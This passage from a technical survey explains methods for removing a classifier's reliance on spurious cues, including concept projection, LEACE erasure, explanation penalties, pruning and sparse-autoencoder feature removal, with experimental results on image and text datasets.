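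The choice of layer also matters. Artefacts with fixed positions, such as the border around mountain bikes, were easier to remove at layer 4, while mannequin heads and upper bodies were easier to remove at layer 10. In the stole pictures with rounded corners, the CAV could not separate the corners from the stole. Projecting at layer 4 reduced the corners' relevance, but projecting at layer 10 mainly reduced the stole's relevance.

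### Editing only when a condition holds

P-ClArC edits the activations for every image, including those without the cue. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harm this does and proposed reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only when a chosen condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the cue, that a linear classifier detects the cue in the activations, or both. The network first makes an ordinary prediction, and if the condition holds, it recomputes the later layers from the edited activations.

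With several cues, R-ClArC removes only those whose conditions hold. Let the columns of $V$ be their CAVs and $z$ the mean activation of examples with none of these cues. The edited activations are

$$a-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a-z).$$

This is the smallest change that sets the activations to the clean value along every chosen CAV. The matrix $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ accounts for CAVs that are not perpendicular.

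Bareeva and colleagues planted cues in two sets of synthetic bird images. In the first, they added a green box to a third of one class's training images and changed those images' labels to the other class, making the box a backdoor. In the second, they added one to ten background objects to half the images of one of the ten classes. The third dataset was ISIC 2019, where plasters, skin markings and light reflections occur naturally. The table gives accuracy on images without the cues. R-ClArC applied its correction only when both the class and cue conditions were met.

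| Data | Network | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, green box | ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 97.6% |
| Birds, green box | VGG-16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 98.8% |
| Birds, green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| Birds, ten objects | ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| Birds, ten objects | VGG-16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
| Birds, ten objects | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% |
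| ISIC 2019 | ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ISIC 2019 | VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| ISIC 2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

P-ClArC did so much damage because the CAVs overlapped with valid features. For some of the ten background objects, the CAV had a cosine similarity of up to 0.90 with the average direction of a bird class. The CAV for reflections also responded to pale skin. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* reports that making the CAVs perpendicular to each other before removing one reduces the harm to correlated concepts.

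Anders and colleagues had seen far smaller side effects. In their ImageNet examples, the average normalised logits of clean images moved by at most 0.03. They removed one cue at a time and used separators, whereas Bareeva and colleagues removed up to ten and used pattern-based CAVs. A separator may do less harm partly because it removes less of the cue. Projecting out a direction whose cosine similarity with the cue's true direction is $c$ leaves a share $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the cue's length. For the green box in ResNet-18, the average similarity was 0.82 for the pattern and 0.10 for the separator, so about 57% of the cue's length would remain with the pattern and over 99% with the separator.

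A method can achieve high accuracy on clean images by editing hardly anything, so accuracy on images with the cue matters just as much. On pictures with the green box, R-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 12.1% to 97.0%. This contradicts Anders and colleagues' view that a projection cannot improve generalisation because the weights don't adapt. But VGG-16's accuracy stayed at 27.3% and EfficientNet-B0's at 6.1%. The projection itself failed in both networks, so applying it to fewer images could not help.

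In another test, Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every ISIC test image. VGG-16's accuracy was 20.1% without a repair and 56.8% with P-ClArC. R-ClArC reached only 27.4% when it required both the predicted class and a detected cue, presumably because the detector missed many of the added reflections. Requiring only the class gave 47.7%, and accuracy on clean images was still 78.2%, so the class condition alone was the better compromise for this network. It doesn't need a cue detector, and it makes sense whenever the auditor knows which class the cue supports, because such a cue can only cause an error when the network predicts that class.

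### Erasing everything a linear classifier could use

Researchers working on language models have studied the same problem under the name "concept erasure", usually to keep a classifier from using gender. Their goal is stricter than removing one CAV, because no linear classifier should be able to recover the concept from the edited activations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until the new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

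We used a layer with activations $(q+d,\,d)$ to show why a separator can point away from the cue, and the same example shows why INLP needs several rounds. Here $q$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is an unrelated quantity such as brightness. The projections in the table use $z=0$.

| Edit | Activations afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | $(q+d,\;d)$ |
| Project out the separator $(1,-1)$ | $(q/2+d,\;q/2+d)$ |
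| Project out the next separator too, as in INLP | $(0,\;0)$ |
| Project out the pattern $(1,0)$ | $(0,\;d)$ |
| LEACE | $(\bar q+d,\;d)$ |

Projecting out the separator leaves half the cue in each activation. A second round removes the rest, along with all the information about brightness. Projecting out the pattern removes the cue in one round. This agrees with the language experiments in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), where a single projection along the difference between two group means prevented linear detection, while INLP needed several rounds. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that probing classifiers gave weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour the concept alone.

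The last row of the table shows least-squares concept erasure, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the activations, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix and $k=\operatorname{cov}(a,q)$ their covariance with the cue. If $\Sigma$ can be inverted, LEACE for a single cue is

$$r(a)=a-k\,\frac{u^\top(a-\mu)}{u^\top k},\qquad u=\Sigma^{-1}k.$$

LEACE measures the cue with the separator $u$ and subtracts it along $k$, which points along the pattern. In the example, $u=(1,-1)$ gives $q-\bar q$ exactly, so the edit replaces $q$ with its average and keeps the brightness in both activations.

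### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues prove that after this edit, no linear predictor of the cue does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss. They call this property linear guardedness and show that it holds exactly when examples with and without the cue have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient by Jensen's inequality. Within each group, a linear predictor's average loss is at least the loss of its average output, which is its output at the group's mean activation. If the two means are equal, that output is the same for both groups, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess.

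LEACE changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, of all edits of the form $Pa+b$ that achieve this. P-ClArC with a pattern-based CAV also equalises the means of the examples used to estimate the CAV. It therefore gives the same guarantee for those examples, but usually makes a larger change. P-ClArC gives no such guarantee when the CAV is a separator.

To erase the part of speech from one layer of the language model BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose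 to 78.1%, but the gap measure rose again to 0.158.

The guarantee applies to the data as a whole and may fail within one class. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues note that a linear classifier might still detect gender among nurses after erasure. To prevent this, they train each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes guarding a concept globally from guarding it within each class.

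For a spurious cue, fitting LEACE on all classes together can also make the repair harmful. Suppose half the images are horses and the rest are cars, and a fifth of the horses but none of the cars have a tag. One activation is 1 if the image has a tag and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for a horse and 0 for a car. All the tagged images show horses, but only 44% of the untagged ones do. To give tagged and untagged images the same mean activations, LEACE lowers the horse activation of every tagged horse from 1 to 0.5. A car with the tag pasted on would get a horse activation of $-0.5$, so the tag would become evidence against "horse". If the auditor fits LEACE on the horses alone, the tagged and untagged means differ only in the tag activation, and the horse activation doesn't change.

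*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an extension of LEACE that also keeps the covariance between the activations and the class label unchanged. In the pooled example, the extension does slightly worse than LEACE, since pasting a tag onto an image would lower the horse activation by 0.63 instead of 0.56. If every horse had a tag and nothing else did, the extension would have no solution, because it would have to both remove and preserve the same covariance.

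### Nonlinear use of the cue

A network can still use a linearly guarded cue, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. For example, the earlier watermark, which is white in some images and black in others, might change an activation $a$ from 0 to +1 or −1. If the two colours are equally common, LEACE changes nothing, because the marked and unmarked images already have the same mean activation. But the next layer can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, which is 1 for every marked image and 0 for every unmarked one.

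Even erasing the cue just before the final linear layer may not be enough. If three classes have the logits $a$, $-a$ and 0.5, the network assigns every unmarked image to the third class and every marked image to one of the other two. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves more generally that a classifier with more than two classes can reveal a concept that no two-class linear classifier can detect.

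In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the information remained in the vectors, but this doesn't show that a classifier trained for another task would use it.

Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at every layer, refitting it each time on the activations produced by the earlier edits. This leaves later layers less information to use, but the guarantee at each layer still covers only linear classifiers. They conjecture that hiding a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They consider changing how the model is trained the most promising alternative if erasure at every layer proves unsatisfactory.

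## Repairing a network by penalising or pruning its use of a cue

Projection and LEACE edit only the activations, but other repairs change the weights. Most of these continue training with an extra loss term that penalises use of the cue, while one shrinks the weights with a formula. Depending on the method, the auditor must mark pixels, supply a CAV or just collect some images without the cue.

### Penalties on marked pixels

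The simplest penalty acts on the input gradient. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have the user mark the pixels that should not matter, such as those of the horse tag. Their method, known as RRR, then minimises

$$\sum_n\Big[-\log p_{y_n}(x_n)+\lambda\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_k(x_n)\Big)^2\Big]$$

plus a standard penalty on large weights. Here $p_k(x_n)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, $y_n$ is the correct class, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the user has marked pixel $d$ and 0 otherwise. The first term favours correct answers and the second discourages sensitivity to the marked pixels. There is no matching reward for sensitivity to valid pixels, because even a valid feature can have a small gradient when the image lies far from the decision boundary.

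Suppose a logistic regression model gives the tag weight $w_t$ and predicts "horse" with probability $p$. The derivative of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ with respect to the tag is $w_t(1-2p)$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_t^2(1-2p)^2$, which is close to $\lambda w_t^2$ for confident predictions. Training therefore shrinks the tag's weight and fits the labels with other features. This works even if the training data contain no tagged cars, because the mask supplies the information those images would have provided.

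Ross and colleagues tested RRR on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test set. Test accuracy was 55% without the penalty and about 96% with it, which is the network's normal accuracy on ordinary digits. On a set of tiny artificial images, they could switch a network from one rule to another by annotating about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

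The strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose because the validation images usually contain the cue too, so tuning on them may select too weak a penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal in size. They also describe a variant that needs no user-supplied masks. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains another network that has to avoid them, and repeats the process. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, but the last one sometimes used the grey squares again. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks relies on valid features.

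Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replace the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits the logits into a part $\beta$ due to a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. Their method, CDEP, adds

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta(x_{i,S})-e_{i,S}\big\|_1$$

to the loss, where $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution that pixel group $S$ should make in image $i$. For an artefact, this is zero. The decomposition needs only a forward pass, so training doesn't have to compute the gradient of a gradient, as RRR does.

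One test of CDEP used photographs of skin lesions, in which about half the benign images and none of the malignant ones had a coloured plaster. A program made masks of the plasters by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and selecting those that differed clearly from white skin. On test images without plasters, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving out the training images with plasters gave 0.88. RRR lowered the AUC to 0.75, although memory limits had prevented a proper search for its best settings. Since no malignant image had a plaster, these figures don't show whether the repaired network would recognise a melanoma beside a plaster.

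Masks are useful only if the cue occupies its own pixels. Rieger and colleagues also gave each digit its own colour in training and reversed the colours in the test set. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can cover one without the other. The team therefore used CDEP to penalise the contributions of individual pixels, because a single pixel carries colour but not shape. The table compares accuracy on the reversed-colour test set with accuracy on the digits with grey squares.

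| Cue | No penalty | RRR | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Colour | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

All three penalties work when the cue is in a corner of the image. When the cue is colour, only CDEP beats the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, and it still leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### Penalising a direction instead of pixels

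A CAV can represent a cue that has no location, so Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, move the penalty into a hidden layer. Let $S_k(x)=\nabla g_k(a(x))\cdot h$ be the sensitivity of the logit of class $k$ to the cue's CAV $h$, the same quantity that TCAV uses. Their method, right reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), adds a multiple of

$$L_{RR}(x)=\Big(\sum_k m_k\,S_k(x)\Big)^2$$

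to the loss and fine-tunes the layers after the CAV. As in A-ClArC, the earlier layers stay frozen.

The weights $m_k$ determine which classes the repair affects. Suppose a tag raises the "horse" logit by 2 and lowers the "car" logit by 2. If both weights are 1, the sensitivities cancel and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give every class a random weight of 1 or −1 for each image. In the example, the penalty is then 0 half the time and 16 otherwise, so it averages $2^2+2^2=8$. In general, the average is $\sum_k S_k^2$, so sensitivities of opposite sign don't cancel on average.

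Setting $m_k$ to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest limits the repair to that class. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a network that had learned to recognise the tench, a fish, by a timestamp. Timestamps also raised the logits of classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", for which digits are valid evidence. A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy on those classes, whereas RR-ClArC limited to "tench" did not.

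They compared the repairs on four datasets. In hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group. In skin lesions, they hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images. In ImageNet, they put a timestamp on half the tench pictures. They also put it on 0.1% of all images and relabelled those "tench", which made this cue partly a backdoor. In photographs of celebrities, they used a natural cue, shirt collars, which rarely appear with blond hair. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images with the cue.

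| Cue | No repair | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

RRR did not correct the reliance on brightness because the brightness mask covers the whole image, so the penalty applies to valid and invalid features alike. RR-ClArC came first or tied for first on every dataset with all three networks tested, though some of its leads were smaller than the standard errors. On clean images, VGG-16 lost at most 1.9 percentage points, but EfficientNet-B0 lost considerably more, with drops of 5.5 points on the skin lesions and 4.6 on the celebrities. Training VGG-16 took about 20% longer with RR-ClArC and about 73% longer with RRR.

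RR-ClArC requires labels showing which images of the affected class contain the cue, but no pixel masks or examples of the cue in other classes. Delzer and Bender see the need for such labels as a practical obstacle for many repair methods. A poor CAV also weakens RR-ClArC's repair.

### Pruning what approved images do not use

All these penalties require someone to have already found the cue. A person who downloads a trained model may have only a few hundred images, none of which contains the cue, so every attribution map looks reasonable. For this case, *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) proposes explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM), which preserves the parts of the network used by the images the user has approved and weakens the rest.

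In LRP and several related methods, the relevance that neuron $j$ passes down to neuron $i$ has the form $a_iw_{ij}d_j$, where $d_j$ depends mostly on the later layers. EGEM chooses new weights $w_{ij}$ for a layer by minimising

$$\sum_{ij}\mathbb E\Big[\big(a_iw_{ij}d_j-a_iw_{ij}^{\text{old}}d_j\big)^2+\lambda\,(w_{ij}d_j)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the approved images. The first part keeps their relevance scores close to the original ones. The second penalises the response the network would have if neuron $i$ became active, even if it never does in these images.

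If one treats $a_i$ and $d_j$ as fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $w_{ij}$ to zero gives

$$w_{ij}=w_{ij}^{\text{old}}\,\frac{m_{ij}}{m_{ij}+\lambda},\qquad m_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i^2d_j^2]}{\mathbb E[d_j^2]}.$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is an average of $a_i^2$ that gives more weight to images with a large $d_j^2$. If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $m_{ij}$ is the mean of $a_i^2$. The repair then only multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 and requires no training.

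With $\lambda=1$, a neuron that responds to horses with an activation of 2 in every approved image keeps $4/5$ of its strength. A neuron for the tag is never active in these images, so it keeps none. A neuron for a valid but rare sign of a horse might have an activation of 3 in 1% of the images and 0 in the rest. Its mean square is then 0.09 and it keeps only 8% of its strength, so the formula suppresses this valid feature almost as much as the spurious tag.

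A neuron may also respond to both the tag and the horse, in which case the approved images preserve its response to both. PCA-EGEM reduces this problem by applying the factors to the principal components of the activations instead of to single neurons. On digits where the cue was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower part, accuracy fell under plain EGEM but stayed high under PCA-EGEM.

Without examples of the cue, nobody can measure how much pruning is enough. Linhardt and colleagues use the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by no more than a chosen amount, 5% in their main tests. With 700 clean images per class, PCA-EGEM was the only method that improved accuracy on skin lesions with a pasted plaster by more than ten percentage points. Retraining the whole network on the same clean images barely changed that accuracy, presumably because training on those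 images did not penalise the network for using the plaster. No method helped on pictures of mountain bikes with a grey frame.

A test on film reviews gave the clearest result. Linhardt and colleagues added a sentence about the writer's "unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, the language model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%. After they applied PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 88.8% with the sentence and 90.1% without it.

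They also pruned a network that recognises blond hair, using 200 approved photographs per class. The pruned network found more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, whom it had often missed. It found fewer of the blond people in hats or blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the network had relied on weaker cues.

For most of the photographs, the researchers knew the cue and had removed the affected images themselves. A real user can't be sure that their collection is clean. If some of the approved horse images contained a tag that nobody had noticed, the formula would help preserve the network's response to it.

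### Repairs for vision transformers

Concept-guided fine-tuning generates its own masks. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ask a language model for the visible features of each class, such as wings and a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation model then locates them in each image. Let $S$ be the set of positions it marks, $\bar S$ the remaining positions, and $\Phi_p$ the AttnLRP relevance at position $p$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is

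$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p-\frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p).$$

A second loss term reinforces the class that the network already predicts, so that accuracy doesn't collapse while the maps change.

Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes, and choosing the features took another 30 per class. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on these classes rose by 7.3 percentage points on ImageNet-A, which collects photographs that standard networks get wrong, and by 6.1 on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds, poses and viewpoints. Accuracy improved slightly more on both datasets for classes left out of the fine-tuning, and it rose by about 0.4 points on ordinary ImageNet images. Much of the benefit comes from focusing the network on the object, even without selecting features. In a separate comparison on one transformer, masks of the whole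 object raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 16.1% to 24.1%, and the feature masks raised it to 26.1%.

These benchmarks change many things at once, so they don't show that the network has stopped using any particular cue. Which features count as valid also depends on the language model, and Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context such as water for ducks. If the language model listed water as a feature of boats, fine-tuning would strengthen the reliance on water that made a classifier fail on a shipwreck on land.

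In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) look for the cue automatically. They split held-out images into two clusters by their last-layer activations, then find the patches that most distinguish each cluster. A vision-language model describes these patches in words so that a person can recognise a cluster built around a spurious cue. In new images, a nearest-neighbour classifier detects similar patches and the method deletes them from the input, which works because a transformer can process an image with patches missing. Finally, Kuhn and colleagues retrain the last layer on images without those patches. They report better average and worst-group accuracy without using group labels.

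A formula can choose the cluster instead of a person. It favours a cluster that comes mostly from one class, where the network is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the other images. The last condition needs images that contain the cue but belong to another class. The method doesn't require anyone to label such images, but the automatic choice works best if the held-out set contains some. In PASCAL VOC, only horses had the tag, so the last condition could not have been measured. To test the repair on skin lesions, Kuhn and colleagues had to make such images by pasting coloured plasters onto pictures of malignant lesions.

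### Clean maps and unchanged decisions

Penalising an explanation may change the explanation and leave the decisions as they were. A gradient describes only small changes, and a network can exploit this. Let $t$ be 0 without the tag and 1 with it, and suppose the tag adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3t-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3t-2)$$

to the logit for "horse". This is 0 at $t=0$ and 1 at $t=1$, but its gradient is zero at both points. RRR and RR-ClArC would find nothing to penalise, although the tag still has its full effect. The manipulated loan scorer with the tax term showed the same gap between explanation and behaviour, there created on purpose.

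Dreyer and colleagues' measurements on EfficientNet-B0 show how far the two can diverge. The table gives the share of LRP relevance on the timestamp and the accuracy on images with a timestamp. Accuracy on clean images was 73.9% before the repairs.

| Repair | Relevance on the timestamp | Accuracy with the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 53.2% |
| RRR | 13.2% | 59.1% |
| A-ClArC | 18.9% | 69.9% |
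| RR-ClArC | 13.2% | 70.8% |

RRR and RR-ClArC left the same amount of relevance on the timestamp, but their accuracies differed by almost 12 points. A-ClArC recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing that relevance. On VGG-16, RRR left the least relevance on the timestamp, 6.8% against 8.7% for RR-ClArC, but its accuracy was 13 points lower.

Elisha and colleagues got a similar result when they dropped the loss term that preserves predictions. The maps then closely matched the object masks, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 81.5% to 79.8%, below its level before fine-tuning, and most of the gain on ImageNet-A disappeared.

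There is also good evidence that penalties can change behaviour. RRR restored normal accuracy on digits whose grey squares had become misleading, and RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the cue in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Dreyer and colleagues also report low sensitivity to the CAV, but this is weaker evidence than the accuracies because RR-ClArC minimises that sensitivity directly.

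A newer objection, from Wang and Lu (2026) in *Inference Dynamics*, is that a correction at a fixed late layer may alter a network's output without removing its dependence on the cue. They run a network on an image and on a copy without the cue, then, one layer at a time, replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. This undoes much of the cue's effect on the logit in early layers, but not in later ones, because the cue's influence has by then spread to other positions. This is a serious problem for repairs confined to the cue's original location. It is less clearly a problem for RR-ClArC, whose CAV pools each channel over all positions. However, RR-ClArC leaves the cue in the frozen layers, so further fine-tuning could lead the network to use it again.

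## Finding and switching off sparse dictionary features

Unlike RRR and RR-ClArC, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels for a known cue. It is a small network that splits a layer's activations into thousands of features. An auditor can look through the features a classifier relies on, pick out those unrelated to the task, and switch them off. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and there is less evidence for it on image classifiers.

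### Why single neurons mix concepts

The neuron that responded to both lipstick and wild boar is a typical case. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Even a layer with two neurons can hold three features:

$$\text{horse}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{tag}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{car}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

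The first neuron's activation rises with horses and falls with tags and cars, while the second's rises with tags and falls with cars, so neither neuron represents a single concept. This arrangement works only when few features are present at once, because all three at equal strength would cancel out.

A photograph with a horse of strength 2 and a tag of strength 1 has activations $(1.5,\,0.87)$. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves $(1.5,\,0)$, which understates the horse's strength, and the same edit would damage the activations for pictures of cars. Subtracting the tag's vector instead leaves $(2,\,0)$, the activations for the horse alone.

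### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover such directions from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns the activations $a$ into one number per feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those numbers:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,a+b_E),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i f_i v_i+b.$$

The vector $v_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. There are usually many more features than neurons. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, training minimises

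$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero, so a few features have to account for each input. The decoder directions $v_i$ normally have length one. Without this constraint, training could halve every $f_i$ and double every $v_i$, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

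The L1 penalty also shrinks feature activations below their true strength. If a feature's true strength is 3 and $\lambda=1$, the loss $(3-f)^2+f$ is smallest at an activation of $f=2.5$. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

Some error $\varepsilon(a)=a-\hat a$ always remains, so the exact decomposition is

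$$a=\sum_i f_i(a)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(a).$$

None of this requires labels, and people name the features afterwards, much as they name channels.

### Attributing a decision to a feature and removing it

Let $m$ be the output to explain, such as a logit. The attribution of feature $i$ is its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the gradient:

$$f_i(a)\;v_i\cdot\nabla_a m.$$

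This estimates how far $m$ would fall if the feature were zero, and one backward pass gives the estimate for every feature. In the example, suppose the logit for "horse" is $a_1+2a_2$, so its gradient is $(1,2)$. The estimates are 2 for the horse feature and 1.23 for the tag feature, which add up to the logit, 3.23. They are exact here because the logit is linear. In real networks, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that this method underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation, much as integrated gradients does.

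To switch off a set $S$ of features, one subtracts their contributions:

$$a'=a-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(a)\,v_i.$$

This is the same as zeroing the features in the reconstruction and then adding the reconstruction error back. Using the reconstruction without the error would change the network's behaviour even if no feature were switched off.

Like LEACE, this method measures the cue with one vector (the encoder's) and subtracts along another (the decoder direction). Unlike P-ClArC, it changes nothing for an image in which the chosen features are inactive.

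*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies an SAE with 24,576 features to a CLIP vision transformer. One feature responded to blue feathers. When the researchers lowered its activation for a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a grey bird of the same family.

### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used this edit in a repair method called SHIFT ("Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming"). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, where the task was to tell professors from nurses. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A second, balanced set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They attached linear classifiers to two language models, Pythia-70M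 and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained the classifiers on the biased set.

SHIFT has four steps. The researchers first computed the attribution of SAE features throughout each model, using the classifier's performance on the biased biographies as $m$, and kept those above a threshold, which left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They then read each feature in an online viewer, which shows the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to predict. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. Next they set these features to zero. The optional last step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased biographies using the edited activations.

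The table gives results on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier predicts the class that was paired with the person's gender in the training data, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
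| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

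The profession and gender figures can be combined to find the classifier's accuracy on people who did not fit the training pattern. Let $A$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $B$ its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The profession figure is $(A+B)/2$ and the gender figure is $(A+1-B)/2$. For the unrepaired Pythia classifier, $A$ is 99.3% and $B$ is 24.5%. SHIFT changed them to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

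On Gemma, switching off the features nearly eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender but also made it worse at recognising professions. Retraining repaired that damage. Gender still predicted the labels during retraining, but the edited activations apparently contained too little information about it for the linear classifier to use.

The comparisons support using SAE features over neurons. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced set to choose the neurons that most influenced gender predictions, the repair worked poorly, because those neurons also carried information about profession. The strongest competing method is the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of concept vectors. It did much better than SHIFT on Gemma until the retraining step.

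### What replaces the disambiguating data

In the biased training set, the gender and profession labels are identical, so training cannot favour a profession classifier over a gender classifier. In SHIFT, a person chooses between them by judging that a pronoun is not evidence of someone's job. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to score the result and to build the comparison methods, but SHIFT itself did not use it.

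The SAEs were trained on general text, where men and women presumably appear in many professions, so gender and nursing could become separate features. SHIFT therefore needs no labelled disambiguating data, but it benefits from unlabelled text in which the cue and the class don't always occur together.

The experiment is an easy test of human review because the researchers had created the bias themselves and knew what to look for. Without that knowledge, someone auditing the ovarian follicle classifier might see a feature for "large follicle" and approve it.

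A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too simple. Ten of the 55 Pythia features belong to the embedding, which represents single words before the model combines them. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The post also describes a repair that needs no SAE, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and then train a classifier on an early layer. This reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, matching SHIFT with retraining. The same method gave 86.5% on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

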